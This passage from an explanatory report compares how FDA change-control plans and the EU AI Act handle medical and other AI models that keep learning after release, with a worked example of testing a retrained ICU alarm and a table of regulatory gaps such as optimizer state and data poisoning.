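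Boundaries are easiest to set when an update changes a single number. If software may move an alarm threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, the manufacturer can test settings across that range before approval. Projection in adaptive control similarly keeps parameters within preset limits. A manufacturer that retrains a neural network cannot test every combination of a million weights, so it has to test each new version instead. It would not have time to do so if the device changed after every patient.

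The plan should also state whether all devices will receive the same update. If versions will differ between sites or patients, the plan should explain which local conditions justify the difference, and the labelling should describe the version in use at each site.

In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer has software that recommends ventilator settings and retrains it to improve results for patients with a condition on which it previously had too little data. The manufacturer checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, as its plan requires, and releases the update only at the relevant sites. The update needs no new application. In a variant, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding what the right answer was), so it needs a new application even though the plan covered the intended change.

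Hospitals also build models for their own use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (2026) reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that Congress should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

### Retraining a hospital alarm

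Another of the agency's examples is software that reads heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. The example leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original version detects 90% of episodes, and the plan tolerates a loss of at most 5 percentage points. The plan might then work like this:

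| Stage | Provision for the alarm |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Retraining on new data to reduce false alarms |
| Needs a new application | Claiming to predict instability before it begins, even if the retrained model can do so |
| Tested before release | Significantly fewer false alarms, and a detection rate shown to be within 5 points of the original |
| Monitored after release | Missed episodes, false alarms and adverse events, for each version and patient group |
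| Undone | Return to the previous version if missed episodes exceed a set limit |

If the new version fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version in service. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The agency is less strict about rollback, asking only whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for it, "if applicable".

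The test is difficult because emergencies are rare. Suppose one unit has 40 episodes in a year and the retrained model detects 36. That is still 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%, so the true rate could be well below the 85% limit. At the same measured rate, the manufacturer would need about 200 episodes, or five years of data from that unit, to rule out a loss of more than 5 points. Even then, a model exactly as good as the original would pass only about half the time. (These figures treat the original's 90% as exact. Running both versions on the same episodes could reduce the number needed.)

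Sparse data therefore weakens the test for releasing an update as well as the training, so the wording of the pass criterion matters. A test that checked only for a statistically significant drop would pass a version that detected 33 of the 40 episodes, because the confidence interval would still include 90%. The agency's example instead requires the manufacturer to show that any loss is within the margin, so an update with too little data to show this isn't released.

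Pooling data helps because ten similar units would supply 200 episodes in about six months. The agency also recommends that test data generally come from several sites that supplied none of the training data. But a pooled result may not show whether a version tailored to one hospital works there, so site-specific updates are the hardest to test properly.

The agency also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. These comparisons might have revealed the slow decline of Kongsilp's shopping agents.

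Frequent updates create another problem because developers who reuse the same test data gradually tune their models to it. The agency asks how developers will prevent this. Collecting 200 new episodes to test each version would be safest, but for this alarm it would limit ten hospitals to about two updates a year.

### The EU's rule on feedback loops

A correct alarm can look false if staff treat the patient in time to prevent the emergency. If the trainer then labels the alarm as false, the retrained model will learn not to raise an alarm for similar patients.

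Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change the data it later receives, so that it no longer resembles the data the model learned from.

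For the alarm, the manufacturer could have clinicians review each case alongside its treatment record and exclude cases where nobody can tell what would have happened without treatment. The article does not define "as far as possible", so it is unclear how much review would be enough.

The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's plans. Normally, a provider must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. But under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

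This exception is less demanding than the American procedure in one respect. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so a provider could define its future changes without a regulator reviewing them first.

The Act relies on monitoring after a system is released, and its preamble calls monitoring key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as a malfunction that causes death or serious harm to health. Reporting helps when an alarm fails visibly, but a death caused by a missed alarm may look like an ordinary death in intensive care.

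### Which EU duties apply now

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
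| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The last row includes medical devices, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms. Their manufacturers got an extra year to comply, and providers of Annex III systems got an extra 16 months. Existing EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

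The duties could still narrow for some products, because the Omnibus lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where other product laws already give equal protection.

Providers also have few standards to follow. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the official standards, but by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. The others, including those needed for Article 15, were still in development.

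Even after the duties take effect, they will not cover many continually updated models, because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended use. An assistant that grades exams would be high-risk, but one that explains homework probably would not be, and neither would Cursor's code-completion model.

### What the rules leave out

Neither text deals directly with what a quiet stretch leaves behind in the trainer:

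| Issue | FDA guidance (2024) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer state | Not mentioned, though optimization methods are among the things a plan may change | Not mentioned |
| Rare informative data | Questions about sample size, small patient groups and when to retrain | A duty to assess whether enough suitable data is available |
| Data poisoning | A question about preventing malicious additions and deletions | A duty to guard against it, where appropriate |
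| Timing of poisoned data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The American guidance addresses the problem more directly. It includes questions about how manufacturers will limit overfitting and prevent anyone from deliberately overtraining the model on repeated data. Repeating a few lessons may also have harmed Kongsilp's agents, although no attacker was involved.

The guidance also includes questions about when to retrain, with examples such as after reaching a certain amount of new data, after detecting a change in the data, or on a fixed schedule. If a month had only two confirmed emergencies, the alarm would be retrained on those two under a fixed monthly schedule, but with a minimum data requirement the trainer would have to wait for more. The guidance does not recommend one trigger over another.

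Regulators have good reason to focus on test results. A test that detects missed emergencies works whether the cause is Adam's second-moment estimate, a poor reward scale or a wrong label, and it stays valid when developers change optimizers. If every version must pass before release, an oversized update mostly wastes training time.

This protection depends on having enough test cases and on testing every update before it reaches patients. It is weakest for an automatic system that learns from rare events at one hospital. The regulator would also need to examine that system's training procedure.

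A manufacturer could add the missing safeguards to its modification protocol without a change in the law. The protocol could set a minimum number of confirmed emergencies for each update, limit how far the weights may move, and specify what happens to the optimizer state after a rollback.
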